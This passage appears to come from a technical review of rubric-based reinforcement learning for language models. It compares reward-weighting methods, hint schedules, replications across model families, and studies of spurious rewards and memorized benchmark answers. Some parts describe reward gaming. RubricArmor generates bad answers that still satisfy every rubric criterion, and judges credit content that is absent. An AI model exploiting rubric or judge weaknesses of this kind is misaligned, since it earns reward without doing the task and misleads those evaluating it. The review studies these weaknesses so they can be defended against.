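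It is reasonable to infer that grouping criteria may suit stronger policies better, but no experiment has tested this directly. The calculation exaggerates the difference if good answers tend to meet several criteria at once, because it assumes independence and so underestimates how often a policy meets every criterion in a group. Smaller groups may help a weak policy. If it meets each criterion with probability 0.3, identical verdicts occur 47% of the time with groups of two criteria, compared with 80% for groups of three.

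The two ProRubric policy sizes only weakly support the inference. ProRubric recovered 38% of the lost appropriateness at 4B and 49% at 8B. Grouping the original criteria recovered 32% at 4B and 35% at 8B, a negligible difference, while the overall rating went from 38% to 55% without any all-or-nothing groups. Something other than all-or-nothing grouping must therefore explain at least part of the larger recovery at 8B.

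Training did lose signal when the team merged all of a question's criteria into a single group, because about two-thirds of the sets of eight answers received identical rewards. The resulting policy matched standard ProRubric on appropriateness but had lower coverage (33.5 versus 35.0).

### Weights that follow the policy

A criterion can stop being useful as the policy improves, so several methods adjust the reward during training. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, May 2026) introduced one called POW3R. It keeps the human-assigned weights for evaluation, but during training it gives more weight to criteria that currently distinguish between the policy's answers. For the weak policy in the table above, POW3R would emphasize the advice to see a doctor, and for the strong one, the dose.

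Tyagi and colleagues trained three starting policies on two datasets, one text-only and one multimodal. POW3R beat plain GRPO with rubric rewards in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same level in 2.5 to 4 times fewer training steps. These totals combine all three policies, so they don't show whether the benefit changes with model size. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-4B, Yazdani and colleagues found that POW3R satisfied 0.9 percentage points more criteria than plain GRPO.

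Other methods shift weight toward criteria the policy often fails. *Focal Reward* (2026) produced the largest gains on the criteria with the most room for improvement, where fixed weights produced only mild gains. But a criterion that every answer fails provides no signal, so if none of the eight answers gives the correct dose, doubling that criterion's weight has no effect on the update.

Emphasizing hard criteria also makes the judge's mistakes matter more, especially for a weak policy, because a larger share of the credits it receives can be false. In a made-up example, a policy gives the correct dose in 2% of its answers, and the judge wrongly credits 5% of the others. Out of 100 answers, 2 earn the credit correctly and 4.9 earn it wrongly, so 71% of the credits are false. If a stronger policy gives the correct dose half the time and the judge's error rate stays the same, only about 5%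 of the credits are false.

Judges give credit for missing content. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and deleted everything that met it, leaving general statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited the criterion in 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini did so in 69.8%. Their method therefore has the judge score separately whether the answer meets the criterion, whether it contains the required content and whether evidence supports it, and uses the lowest of the three scores as the credit.

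MetaRubric then raises the weights of criteria groups that the policy fails more often than average, within limits that keep an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, policies trained with it scored 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than those trained using GRPO with a fixed judge, depending on the starting policy. Fan and Yoon changed the judging, the weights and the wording of the criteria together, so the gains cannot be credited to the weights alone.

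A strong policy has the opposite problem when it has mastered a criterion and can no longer learn from it. *RuACT* (2026) restores the training signal by dividing such a criterion into finer ones. A language model proposes them without seeing the policy's answers, and the method keeps up to three that some answers meet and others fail. The original criterion and its finer versions share the original weight, so the topic counts no more than before. In principle, this could keep one rubric useful for a larger policy.

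### Estimating quality from the pattern of verdicts

Yazdani and colleagues replace the weighted sum with item response theory, which test designers use to estimate a student's ability from answers to questions of different difficulty. Here each answer has an unknown quality z, and each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The model assumes that

probability of meeting the criterion = Φ( a(z − b) )

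Φ is the cumulative normal distribution (the bell curve), which turns any number into a probability. When a is 1 and b is 0, an answer of quality 0 meets the criterion 50% of the time, and an answer of quality 1 meets it 84% of the time. When b is 1, those figures fall to 16% and 50%. A larger a makes the probability rise more steeply with quality, so the verdict is more informative about quality.

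A small network predicts a and b from the question and the text of the criterion, and keeps learning from new verdicts as the policy changes. The method then finds the z that best fits all the verdicts on an answer and uses it as the reward. Because criteria differ in difficulty, two answers that meet the same number of them can get different rewards, so there are fewer ties than with a weighted sum.

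The team trained three policies on each of four datasets, with GPT-5.5 as the judge, and measured the average share of rubric criteria each policy satisfied. Compared with plain GRPO, the item-response reward changed this average by −0.2 percentage points for Qwen3.5-2B, +1.7 for Qwen3.5-4B and +0.1 for Llama-3.1-8B. The effect was larger at 4B than at 2B within the Qwen family, but it was close to zero for the larger Llama model. Each condition had only one training run, so these results don't establish a trend with size.

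For the 4B policy, the improvement was larger on criteria the untrained model often missed. On the hard and very hard criteria in the medical and science data, the item-response reward improved on plain GRPO by 2.8 to 5.6 points. Typical answers were also shorter for all three policies on all four datasets. That is encouraging given how long answers became under additive rewards, although satisfying more criteria does not by itself make an answer more appropriate.

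The method assumes that better answers are more likely to meet every criterion. The medical results under additive aggregation suggest that this sometimes fails, because an answer can meet more criteria while becoming less suitable for the person asking. Yazdani and colleagues suggest estimating several kinds of quality when criteria conflict. They also added artificial errors to the verdicts and found that their reward was more robust than a simple count when the errors affected particular criteria. It was slightly less robust when the judge was too lenient toward long answers, a bias that would matter in rubric training.

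### Showing the policy part of the rubric

Reweighting cannot help when the policy never produces a successful answer. RuscaRL, the method in *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), addresses this by putting criteria in the prompt while the policy writes its training answers. At the start of training, the first answer in a group of eight is written with all the criteria in the prompt, the eighth with none, and the others with amounts in between. The criteria give the policy a better chance of producing some successful answers, and varying how many are included keeps the answers different from one another.

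The hints disappear quickly. In the standard schedule, the share of criteria shown is multiplied by

1 / (1 + e^(125(t − 0.2)))

where t is the fraction of training completed. This factor is 0.99 at 16% of training, 0.5 at 20% and 0.01 at 24%. During each update, the algorithm calculates the answer's probability without the hints, so the policy learns to write such answers unaided. This can turn a criterion that the policy almost never meets into one it sometimes meets. Mahmoud and colleagues' untrained 7B policy, for instance, scored much higher with the rubric in view.

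Zhou and colleagues trained 12 policies on 4,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on the other 500. Some had already learned to follow instructions, while others had only been through pretraining:

| Policy | Instruction-tuned: before → after | Gain | Pretrained only: before → after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.2 → 37.2 | +22.0 | not tested | |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.4 → 56.4 | +33.0 | 8.5 → 46.3 | +37.8 |
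| Qwen2.5-32B | 28.1 → 54.9 | +26.8 | 11.2 → 53.3 | +42.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.2 → 56.5 | +16.3 | 4.7 → 46.3 | +41.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 46.9 → 61.1 | +14.2 | 11.2 → 48.4 | +37.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 10.1 → 33.9 | +23.8 | not tested | |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.5 → 46.0 | +33.5 | 0.0 → 25.8 | +25.8 |

Every policy improved, but the gains did not change consistently with model size. Among the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models, the 7B gained the most. Among the pretrained ones, the 32B gained more than the 7B. In both Qwen3 comparisons, the smaller model gained slightly more. The 3B Llama started below the instruction-tuned 8B Llama and gained 9.7 points less, although Zhou and colleagues say that weaker models benefit more. A very weak model may be unable to use the hints well.

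The settings also differed between policies. The instruction-tuned 7B Qwen2.5 model sampled with more randomness than most others because its answers quickly became too similar under the usual setting. This could help explain why it finished above the 32B model. The hints reached their halfway point at 20% of training for Qwen2.5 models from 3B to 32B, 10% for the 30B Qwen3 models and 30% for the 3B Llama.

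Fine-tuning on a stronger model's answers may not help a model that already performs almost as well. Ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-4.1's answers raised the instruction-tuned 7B model's HealthBench score by 14.9 points but lowered the 30B model's by 3.1. The 30B model started at 46.9, close to GPT-4.1's 47.9, so it had little to learn from those examples. RuscaRL improved both models because they learned from their own answers.

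Most of the gains in the table could come from ordinary rubric training, without hints. Zhou and colleagues compared rubric training with and without hints only on the two 7B Qwen2.5 models. Hints raised the instruction-tuned model's score from 52.0 to 56.4 and the pretrained model's from 42.0 to 46.3, a gain of about 4 points each.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* made the missing comparison, training Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with and without hints in three runs per method, and found no such benefit. At 4B, coverage was 32.1 with or without hints. At 8B, it was 36.5 with hints and 36.4 without. The different rubrics or newer models may explain the discrepancy with the 7B results, but the advantage of hints is not established even for policies of similar size. Hints also did not prevent the fall in appropriateness, on which the 4B policy scored 26.7 with hints and 26.0 without. This is what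 one would expect if the weighted sum is part of the problem, because hints change which answers the policy tries but not how the reward combines the verdicts.

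## Rubric training repeated on other base models

Researchers usually develop a rubric method on one Qwen model. Some then repeat it on a second or third policy to see whether the method depends on the first model. These repeats are easiest to interpret when only the policy changes, but often the rubric writer or the judge changes too.

### Swapping the policy and the rubric model

In *ARCO*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed the two separately. Their policies answer questions that require several facts, such as one asking for the founding year of the university where a certain person taught. At each step, the policy either searches a small set of passages or gives its final answer. A second model, the rubric model, writes three criteria for the step and scores the step on each from −1 to 1. The step's score is the average of the three.

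The rubric model also learns during training to make its scores for all the steps in an attempt add up to 1 if the final answer exactly matches the correct one, and to 0 if not. If it scores two searches and a correct answer at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the total is 0.7 and the loss is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. A KL penalty keeps the criteria from turning into meaningless text. The policy's reward for each action is that action's score plus the scores of all later steps, and training compares this sum with the average for actions at the same position.

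Tian and colleagues used Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B in both roles, in all four combinations. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA, whose questions need two facts each:

| | Qwen rubric model | Llama rubric model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B policy | 42.8 | 41.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B policy | 37.2 | 36.4 |

A policy can evidently learn from a rubric model of another family. Both policies did slightly better with the Qwen rubric model, which Tian and colleagues take as a sign that a stronger evaluator helps policies of either family.

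The gaps are too small to establish that. The test has 500 questions, so 1.4 points is seven questions and 0.8 points is four. A score near 43% has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of questions alone. Comparing policies on the same questions is more precise, but still not precise enough. If two policies disagree on 50 questions, with one right and the other wrong, the standard error of the difference is √50 / 500, or 1.4 points. A seven-question lead would be at least twice its standard error only if the policies disagreed on about a dozen questions or fewer, which is unlikely for models trained separately.

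Differences between training runs add to this uncertainty, and the study gives only one score per combination. Tian and colleagues also chose each run's best checkpoint using the same questions they used to calculate the reported score, so every score includes some luck.

The size of the rubric model made no visible difference. With the 4B Qwen policy, rubric models of 0.6B, 1.7B, 4B and 8B led to scores of 42.8, 42.4, 42.8 and 42.0. A large benefit from a bigger rubric model is therefore unlikely here, but a benefit of a point or two is still possible. Changing the number of criteria per step also showed no clear pattern, with scores of 41.0 for one criterion, 42.8 for three, 40.6 for seven and 42.4 for nine. If these swings are mostly chance, chance could also explain the smaller gaps between rubric models.

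Tian and colleagues suggest that a small rubric model may adapt more easily as the policy changes. The task may also be easy for it, because it learns from a known answer to every question. Its scores for final answers ranked a successful attempt above a failed one 82% to 87% of the time, but its scores for searches did so only 58% to 65% of the time. Much of the reward may therefore reflect whether the final answer is right, which even a small model can learn to predict. The flat result may not extend to tasks without a correct answer.

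### Different rewards on the same two policies

Tian and colleagues also trained both policies with other rewards. Before reinforcement learning, every policy went through a warm-up in which it imitated successful attempts by GPT-4o-mini. One alternative reward was the static rubric method of Gunjal and colleagues, with a fixed judge scoring the whole attempt. Another gave credit only for a correct final answer. 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue are two more sets of questions that require several facts:

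| Test | Policy | Untrained | After warm-up | Static rubric | Correct answer only | ARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-4B | 34.4 | 35.4 | 38.0 | 39.4 | 42.8 |
| HotpotQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 18.4 | 28.0 | 29.6 | 34.6 | 36.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Qwen3-4B | 47.8 | 60.8 | 61.4 | 63.4 | 65.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | Llama-3.2-3B | 26.0 | 51.0 | 53.8 | 58.2 | 59.6 |
| MuSiQue | Qwen3-4B | 19.4 | 23.2 | 26.6 | 24.8 | 27.4 |
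| MuSiQue | Llama-3.2-3B | 9.4 | 12.6 | 16.0 | 18.8 | 21.6 |

With ARCO, the Llama policy gained an average of 8.7 points across the three tests after the imitation warm-up, and the Qwen policy gained 5.3. The difference looks much larger when measured from the untrained models. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, Llama gained 33.6 points and Qwen gained 17.4, but imitation accounted for 25.0 of Llama's 33.6 points.

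On the Qwen policy, the static rubric did about as well as rewarding correct answers alone, trailing by 1.4 and 2.0 points on two tests and leading by 1.8 on the third. On the Llama policy, it trailed on all three, by 5.0, 4.4 and 2.8 points. A team that tested only Qwen could have concluded that the choice between these rewards hardly mattered. Each score comes from one run, so this difference between the policies is suggestive at most.

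ARCO scored highest in all six settings, although it never led the best alternative by more than 2.8 points. Its consistency across two policies is better evidence for the method than any single margin.

### A Llama policy with a Llama rubric writer

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), by researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent's WeChat, describes a rubric writer for open-ended tasks. It reads eight answers from the current policy, then writes yes-or-no criteria, which a frozen model applies. Training rewards the writer for criteria that only some of the answers meet. If a share v of the answers meets a criterion, the criterion earns v(1 − v), which is 0.25 when half the answers meet it and 0 when all or none do. An irrelevant criterion can also split the answers, so the writer earns a second reward when its criteria correctly rank other answers whose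 order is already known.

The researchers ran the whole procedure on Qwen3-8B and repeated it on Llama-3.1-8B. DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged the results:

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Gain | Llama-3.1-8B | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 38.5 → 67.1 | +28.6 | 15.3 → 28.7 | +13.4 |
| ArenaHard 2.0 | 9.0 → 21.0 | +12.0 | 0.4 → 1.4 | +1.0 |
| WildBench | 16.4 → 30.7 | +14.3 | −17.1 → −7.7 | +9.4 |
| WritingBench | 57.8 → 64.3 | +6.5 | 39.1 → 47.5 | +8.4 |

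Both policies improved on every test, and the Qwen policy gained more points on three of the four. The order can change in relative terms, as on AlpacaEval 2, where the Llama policy's win rate grew by 88% and the Qwen policy's by 74%.

Neither measure isolates the effect of the policy's family, because the Llama run also used a Llama model to write the rubrics, and that writer learned less than the Qwen one. On the judging benchmark RM-Bench, training raised the Qwen writer's accuracy by 17.6 points to 69.8% and the Llama writer's by 4.3 points to 50.2%. The Llama policy may have gained less simply because its rubrics were worse. Training it with the Qwen writer would separate the effect of the policy's family from that of the rubrics.

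The comparison with other rewards also covers only the Qwen policy. With Qwen, the method reached a win rate of 67.1% on AlpacaEval 2, against 58.5% for static rubrics written by a 235B model. Rubrics written this way improved the Llama policy over its untrained version, but the researchers made no other comparison for Llama, so it is unknown whether the method would beat static rubrics there.

Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama-3.1-8B with fixed rubrics. They used GPT-OSS-120B to generate roughly 100,000 questions and their rubrics from scientific and technical documents. GPT-OSS-20B graded the answers with access to the passage behind each question, which Llama was not given. After training, Llama's answers received 71.7% of the available reward on questions not used in training.

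The trained Llama policy also did better than the untrained model on four tests that the team had not built from these documents: the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH, and two versions of GPQA. All four have known answers. Gains in mathematics are more informative for Llama than for Qwen, because some Qwen models improve in mathematics even with random rewards. The team trained only one policy, so the study adds a successful case outside the Qwen family but does not show how the gain depends on model family.

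### Larger mixture-of-experts policies

Zhang and colleagues, whose QUBRIC judge comparison used Qwen2.5-32B, also trained GLM-4.5-Air. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 106 billion parameters, of which it uses 12 billion per token. The two policies therefore differ in family, size and architecture. Claude Sonnet 4.6 evaluated both, and the gains over the starting models were as follows:

| Policy | Training steps | ArenaHard, hard prompts | ArenaHard, creative writing | PLawBench |
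|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 60 | +2.6 | +5.1 | +4.2 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 50 | +4.2 | +5.2 | +4.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 90 | +4.8 | +11.4 | +6.9 |

After 50 steps, the GLM policy's gains in creative writing and legal reasoning were almost the same as the Qwen policy's after 60. The GLM policy's much larger gains by step 90 may therefore reflect longer training rather than a better match between the method and the model. The Qwen policy might also have continued to improve with more training.

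GLM-4.5-Air improved when trained on rubrics and questions that the team had tailored to a Qwen policy, so material chosen for one policy can still improve another. To write the rubrics, the team had a model compare the Qwen policy's answers with those of stronger models and turn what the Qwen answers lacked into criteria. The team then kept only questions on which the Qwen policy passed 20% to 50% of the criteria. Without this filter, the Qwen policy scored 6.8 points lower on hard prompts. Selecting questions by GLM's own pass rate might have worked better, but that would need a separate test.

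A method's side effects may also carry over to other base models. On Qwen2.5-32B, QUBRIC raised the score on AdvancedIF, which uses rubrics to check instruction following, from 82.2 to 84.2. But it lowered the score on IFEval, a test of strict formatting, from 84.0 to 82.3. Zhang and colleagues note that Huang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025). The GLM results cover only the three tests in the table, so it is unclear whether the GLM policy also became worse at formatting.

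The WeChat researchers also applied their method to another large mixture-of-experts model, the 80B WeLM-V4, which writes answers in WeChat's search service. In a live test against the previous production version, they report statistically significant increases in searches, time spent and positive user behaviour, but they withhold the figures for business reasons. This is rare evidence from real users instead of a judge, but it is hard to use here because people may search more or stay longer for reasons other than better answers. Without figures, nobody can compare the effect with the gain at 8B either.

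### Three Qwen policies, the same rubrics

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept the rubrics fixed and trained three policies from the Qwen family. Their method, RubricArmor, tests a rubric for weaknesses before training starts. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms that the answer is bad, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer no longer gets full marks. These steps can repeat for up to seven rounds.

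The team prepared rubrics for 2,000 user questions with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. After training, GPT-4.1 judged the policies. The table gives each policy's starting score, with its gain in brackets. The AlpacaEval 2 scores correct for length and the Arena-Hard scores for style:

| Policy | BiGGen-Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.2 (+2.0) | 15.6 (+8.7) | 26.6 (+2.7) |
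| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.1 (+3.9) | 28.9 (+4.7) | 53.5 (+3.1) |
| Qwen3-4B | 76.5 (+2.2) | 40.0 (+2.5) | 72.0 (+3.6) |

The policy that gained most differed by benchmark. On AlpacaEval 2, gains shrank as the starting score rose, which suggests that weaker policies benefit more. The Arena-Hard results suggest the opposite. Whether rubric training appears to help small or weak models most could therefore depend on which benchmark a team reports.

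The ranking of rubric methods also changed with the policy. Yang and colleagues compared RubricArmor with four other ways of generating rubrics. One of them, TICK, which turns each question into a checklist, came last on AlpacaEval 2 with both Qwen2.5 policies (3B and 7B) but second with Qwen3-4B. Another, RocketEval, came second with the 7B policy and last with Qwen3-4B. RubricArmor came first with all three policies, but its lead over the next method fell from 1.5 points at 3B to 1.3 at 7B and 0.3 with Qwen3-4B. The five methods were less than 2 points apart with Qwen3-4B, so chance may account for much of the reordering there.

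### What a second policy can establish

The next table gives one result for each method and policy. For ARCO, the gain includes the warm-up.

| Method | Policy | Size | Test | Evaluated by | Gain over the starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCO | Qwen3 | 4B | HotpotQA | Exact match | +8.4 |
| ARCO | Llama-3.2 | 3B | HotpotQA | Exact match | +18.0 |
| DynamicRubric | Qwen3 | 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +28.6 |
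| DynamicRubric | Llama-3.1 | 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +13.4 |
| QUBRIC | Qwen2.5 | 32B | ArenaHard, hard prompts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.6 |
| QUBRIC | GLM-4.5-Air | 106B (12B active) | ArenaHard, hard prompts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +4.8 |
| Rubric-grounded training | Llama-3.1 | 8B | Four reasoning tests | Known answers | Positive on all four |
| RubricArmor | Qwen2.5 | 3B | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | GPT-4.1 | +8.7 |
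| RubricArmor | Qwen2.5 | 7B | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | GPT-4.1 | +4.7 |
| RubricArmor | Qwen3 | 4B | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | GPT-4.1 | +2.5 |

Every policy improved, including those from outside the Qwen family, so rubric training can work on other base models. The gains cannot be ranked across methods because the tests and evaluators differ. The table also gives no error margin for the difference between two policies trained with the same method. Zhang and colleagues label their main transfer results as single runs, and the published comparisons for ARCO, DynamicRubric and RubricArmor give one score per policy and reward, with no spread across seeds. Seed variation probably does not explain a gain of 28.6 points, but it could explain a difference of 2 points between two policies' gains.

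A successful repeat on another base model also does not show that the same settings suit both. In the ARCO runs on HotpotQA, the Qwen policy reached its best checkpoint after 1 hour 22 minutes of training on rubric scores, and the Llama policy after 2 hours 38 minutes. On 2WikiMultiHopQA the order reversed, and Qwen took 5 hours 48 minutes while Llama took 1 hour 52 minutes. Stopping both policies after the same training time would have favoured one of them. The differences in timing may be partly chance, but they give no reason to use one family's stopping point for another.

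Published repeats probably overstate how often a method carries over to other base models. The team that invented a method usually also runs the repeat, and it has little reason to publish results from a second model on which the method failed. If a method worked on only half of all base models and teams reported only the successes, the table would still show only gains.

Papers do report failures of competing methods. In the ARCO experiments, a reward based on rubrics that change during training left the Qwen3-4B policy at 32.2% on HotpotQA, below both its score after the warm-up and the untrained model's 34.4%. In the RubricArmor experiments, training with TICK's checklists slightly lowered the style-corrected Arena-Hard scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B. These cases show that a rubric reward can leave a policy no better or even make it worse, but they don't give a reliable failure rate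 either, because teams may tune a competitor's method less carefully than their own.

The range of base models is also narrow. Six of the ten policies in the table are Qwen models, three are Llama models and one is a GLM model. Llama-3.1-8B appears twice and is also one of the few non-Qwen policies in the studies by Goel et al., Yazdani et al. and Zhou et al. Claims that a method works on another model family are often based on this one model from 2024. None of these studies trained a dense non-Qwen policy with more than 8 billion parameters.

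## Rewards without information: why model family can mislead

Most rubric studies train Qwen models. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) showed that some Qwen models get much better at mathematics even when trained on spurious rewards, which carry little or no information about whether an answer is correct. If such a reward can raise scores almost as much as a correct one, the rubric may account for little of the improvement seen after rubric training.

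### Five rewards and ten policies

Shao and colleagues trained ten policies with GRPO, changing only the rule that gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Their main policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a Qwen model specialized in mathematics. It started at 49.4% on MATH-500, a test of 500 mathematics problems, and gained the following after 300 training steps:

| Reward | Which answers get a 1 | Gain in points |
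|---|---|---|
| Correct | Those that match the known solution | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | +27.1 |
| Incorrect | Those that match a particular wrong answer | +24.1 |
| Random | Each answer with a probability of 50% | +21.4 |
| Format | Those that put any final answer in a box | +13.8 |

For the majority-vote reward, the team sampled 64 answers to each question before training and took the most common one as the label. For the incorrect reward, they kept only the questions where that label was wrong. Many of these wrong labels were close to the right answer, which may be why rewarding them helped.

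The random reward carries no information about whether an answer is correct. The team also tried giving a reward of 1 with probabilities of 0.1%, 30% and 70%, and accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points each time. With a probability of zero, accuracy did not change, because identical rewards give no training signal.

The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, at 1.5B and 7B, also improved clearly with every reward except the random one. Outside the Qwen family, OLMo-2-7B improved substantially only with correct rewards, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct only with informative ones. Most of the Llama and OLMo policies stayed about the same or got worse with spurious rewards.

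Shao and colleagues also found that smaller models were generally less likely to benefit from spurious rewards. With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took more than 100 steps to improve, while most other combinations of reward and Qwen2.5-Math model showed improvement within 50. The researchers suspect that larger models retain more from pretraining that later training can bring out.

The team then reran two published methods on all ten policies. One rewards agreement with the majority answer on unlabelled test questions, and the other trains on a single labelled example. Both worked about as well as correct rewards on Qwen models but often failed on the other models.

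### A habit the model already had

Shao and colleagues attribute much of the Qwen2.5-Math gain to what they call code reasoning. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 answers, although it could not run the code and had to predict the output itself. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. (A table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but only 28.0% fits the overall score of 49.4%.) During training with random rewards, the share of answers with code rose to as much as 95.6%.

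This change could explain about 10 points of the 21.4-point gain, or less than half. If answers with and without code had kept their original accuracy, the new mix would have scored 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0, or about 59.5%. This estimate is rough because it assumes that code helps equally on every question.

To test whether code causes the improvement, the team made untrained models begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python":

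| Model | Usual prompt | Forced to start with Python | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4% | 64.4% | +15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2% | 60.4% | +24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6% | 22.2% | −19.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8% | 15.2% | −21.6 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 9.0% | 7.8% | −1.2 |

Adding one sentence to the prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B about half as much as training with correct rewards did. The same sentence hurt Qwen2.5-7B, which already wrote code in 92.2% of its answers but was more accurate when it didn't. When rewards improved that model, 94% of the gain came from questions on which it stopped writing code. Even two Qwen2.5 models of the same size can therefore improve through opposite changes, one by writing more code and the other by writing less.

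An OLMo model can benefit in the same way. A fine-tuned version of OLMo-2-7B wrote code in 98.0% of its answers, which hurt its performance, and it got worse when trained with the format or incorrect reward. When the reward was also withheld from any answer containing the word "python", the model gained 8.9 points with the format reward and 5.5 with the incorrect reward.

Code reasoning explains only part of the gains. Withholding the reward from answers with code stopped the format reward from helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but the incorrect reward still worked as well as before on MATH-500. The starting score also depends on the prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post by the same team, reports that a prompt with irrelevant text improved the untrained model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over Qwen's default prompt. Some of the apparent learning may therefore only correct for a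 poorly suited prompt.

### Clipping and entropy

None of this explains why rewards assigned by coin toss would push a model toward its better habits. If most of the rewarded answers are correct, so are most of the penalized ones. Four answers with rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0 get advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. The opposite rewards are equally likely and reverse every sign, so the average update is zero.

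Shao and colleagues think GRPO's clipping rule breaks this symmetry. At a common setting, raising a token's probability by more than 20% in one update brings no further gain in the training objective. A token with a probability of 0.8 can rise to 0.96, but one with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. This favours whatever the model already tends to do. When the team turned clipping off, random rewards no longer produced a reliable gain, although some unclipped runs still improved a lot. They offered clipping as a hypothesis in June 2025 and stated it as the explanation in a February 2026 revision.

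By then, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had published evidence against it in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, several times with clipping and several times without. Clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. The model often improved without clipping and sometimes got worse with it. They also calculated that, in these settings, the ordinary part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping.

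Chen and colleagues found that entropy, a measure of how widely a policy spreads its probability over possible outputs, fell with clipping and rose without it. Accuracy could improve in either case, so a more concentrated policy cannot be the general cause of the improvement. On harder training questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's policy became more concentrated without the model getting better.

Their own explanation is that random rewards do less damage to a policy that is already accurate. Suppose a group has G answers, of which n are correct. Correct rewards would give the correct answers a total advantage, before dividing by the standard deviation, of

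n(G − n) / G

With 16 answers, this total is 4 when 8 are correct and about 0.9 when 15 are correct. Chen and colleagues define damage as the part of the total that random rewards remove, and show that damage shrinks as n rises above half of G.

But the average damage they derive is also n(G − n)/G, so random rewards remove the entire useful signal on average, at any accuracy. The formula explains why random rewards do less damage to an accurate policy and why its training curve is smoother, but not where a gain of 20 points comes from.

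Their experiments still weaken the idea that only Qwen models benefit from random rewards. A Llama-8B model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps of training on random rewards without clipping, before training broke down at around step 150. It also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a weaker model, did not improve similarly.

### Recall of memorized answers

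Random rewards might also help a model recall test answers it saw in pretraining. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this idea with random rewards, rewards for any wrong answer, and rewards for matching the model's most common wrong answer. It found signs that Qwen2.5's pretraining data had included benchmark questions, so it introduced a generator of new arithmetic problems. According to Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, correct rewards produced lasting gains on the new problems, but random and incorrect rewards did not.

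In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of recall inside the model. They measured perplexity, which is lower when text is more predictable to a model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards, the answers to MATH-500 questions became more predictable to it, but the full text of questions and answers became less so. In Llama and OLMo models, both became less predictable. They also copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one and traced the retrieval of answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. They could increase or reduce the effect on contaminated tests by strengthening or weakening particular neurons in those layers.

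Yan and colleagues also gave several untrained models only the beginning of each benchmark question, to see whether they could complete and answer it. Qwen3-8B showed the same signs of memorization as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B did not. This matters for rubric research because several studies use Qwen3-8B as a policy.

The evidence for recall could also include questions that the model had learned to answer by a better method, such as writing code. Yan and colleagues counted a question as leaked whenever the model got it wrong before training and right afterward.

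Results from Shao and colleagues are mixed on whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B was recalling memorized answers. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, incorrect and random rewards each raised its score by 10.2 points. On AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the training data of every model in the study, all rewards other than correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. This difference is consistent with recall. But even before training with these rewards, the model kept answering correctly when familiar questions were given different numbers, which it could not do by repeating a stored answer. It stopped using code when the story in the questions changed. It may have memorized types of problem and ways to solve them, as well as particular answers.

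Recall also cannot explain every gain. The model still improved slightly on LiveMathBench, which Yan and colleagues use as a test free of leaked questions, and it improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute this to better formatting or to abilities the model already had.

### The same answers and rewards, two checkpoints

Mao and colleagues propose that the result depends on the model's state when reinforcement learning begins. They trained checkpoints from different points in the development of OLMo-2-7B, all with the same size and architecture, and tested them on 200 newly generated arithmetic word problems.

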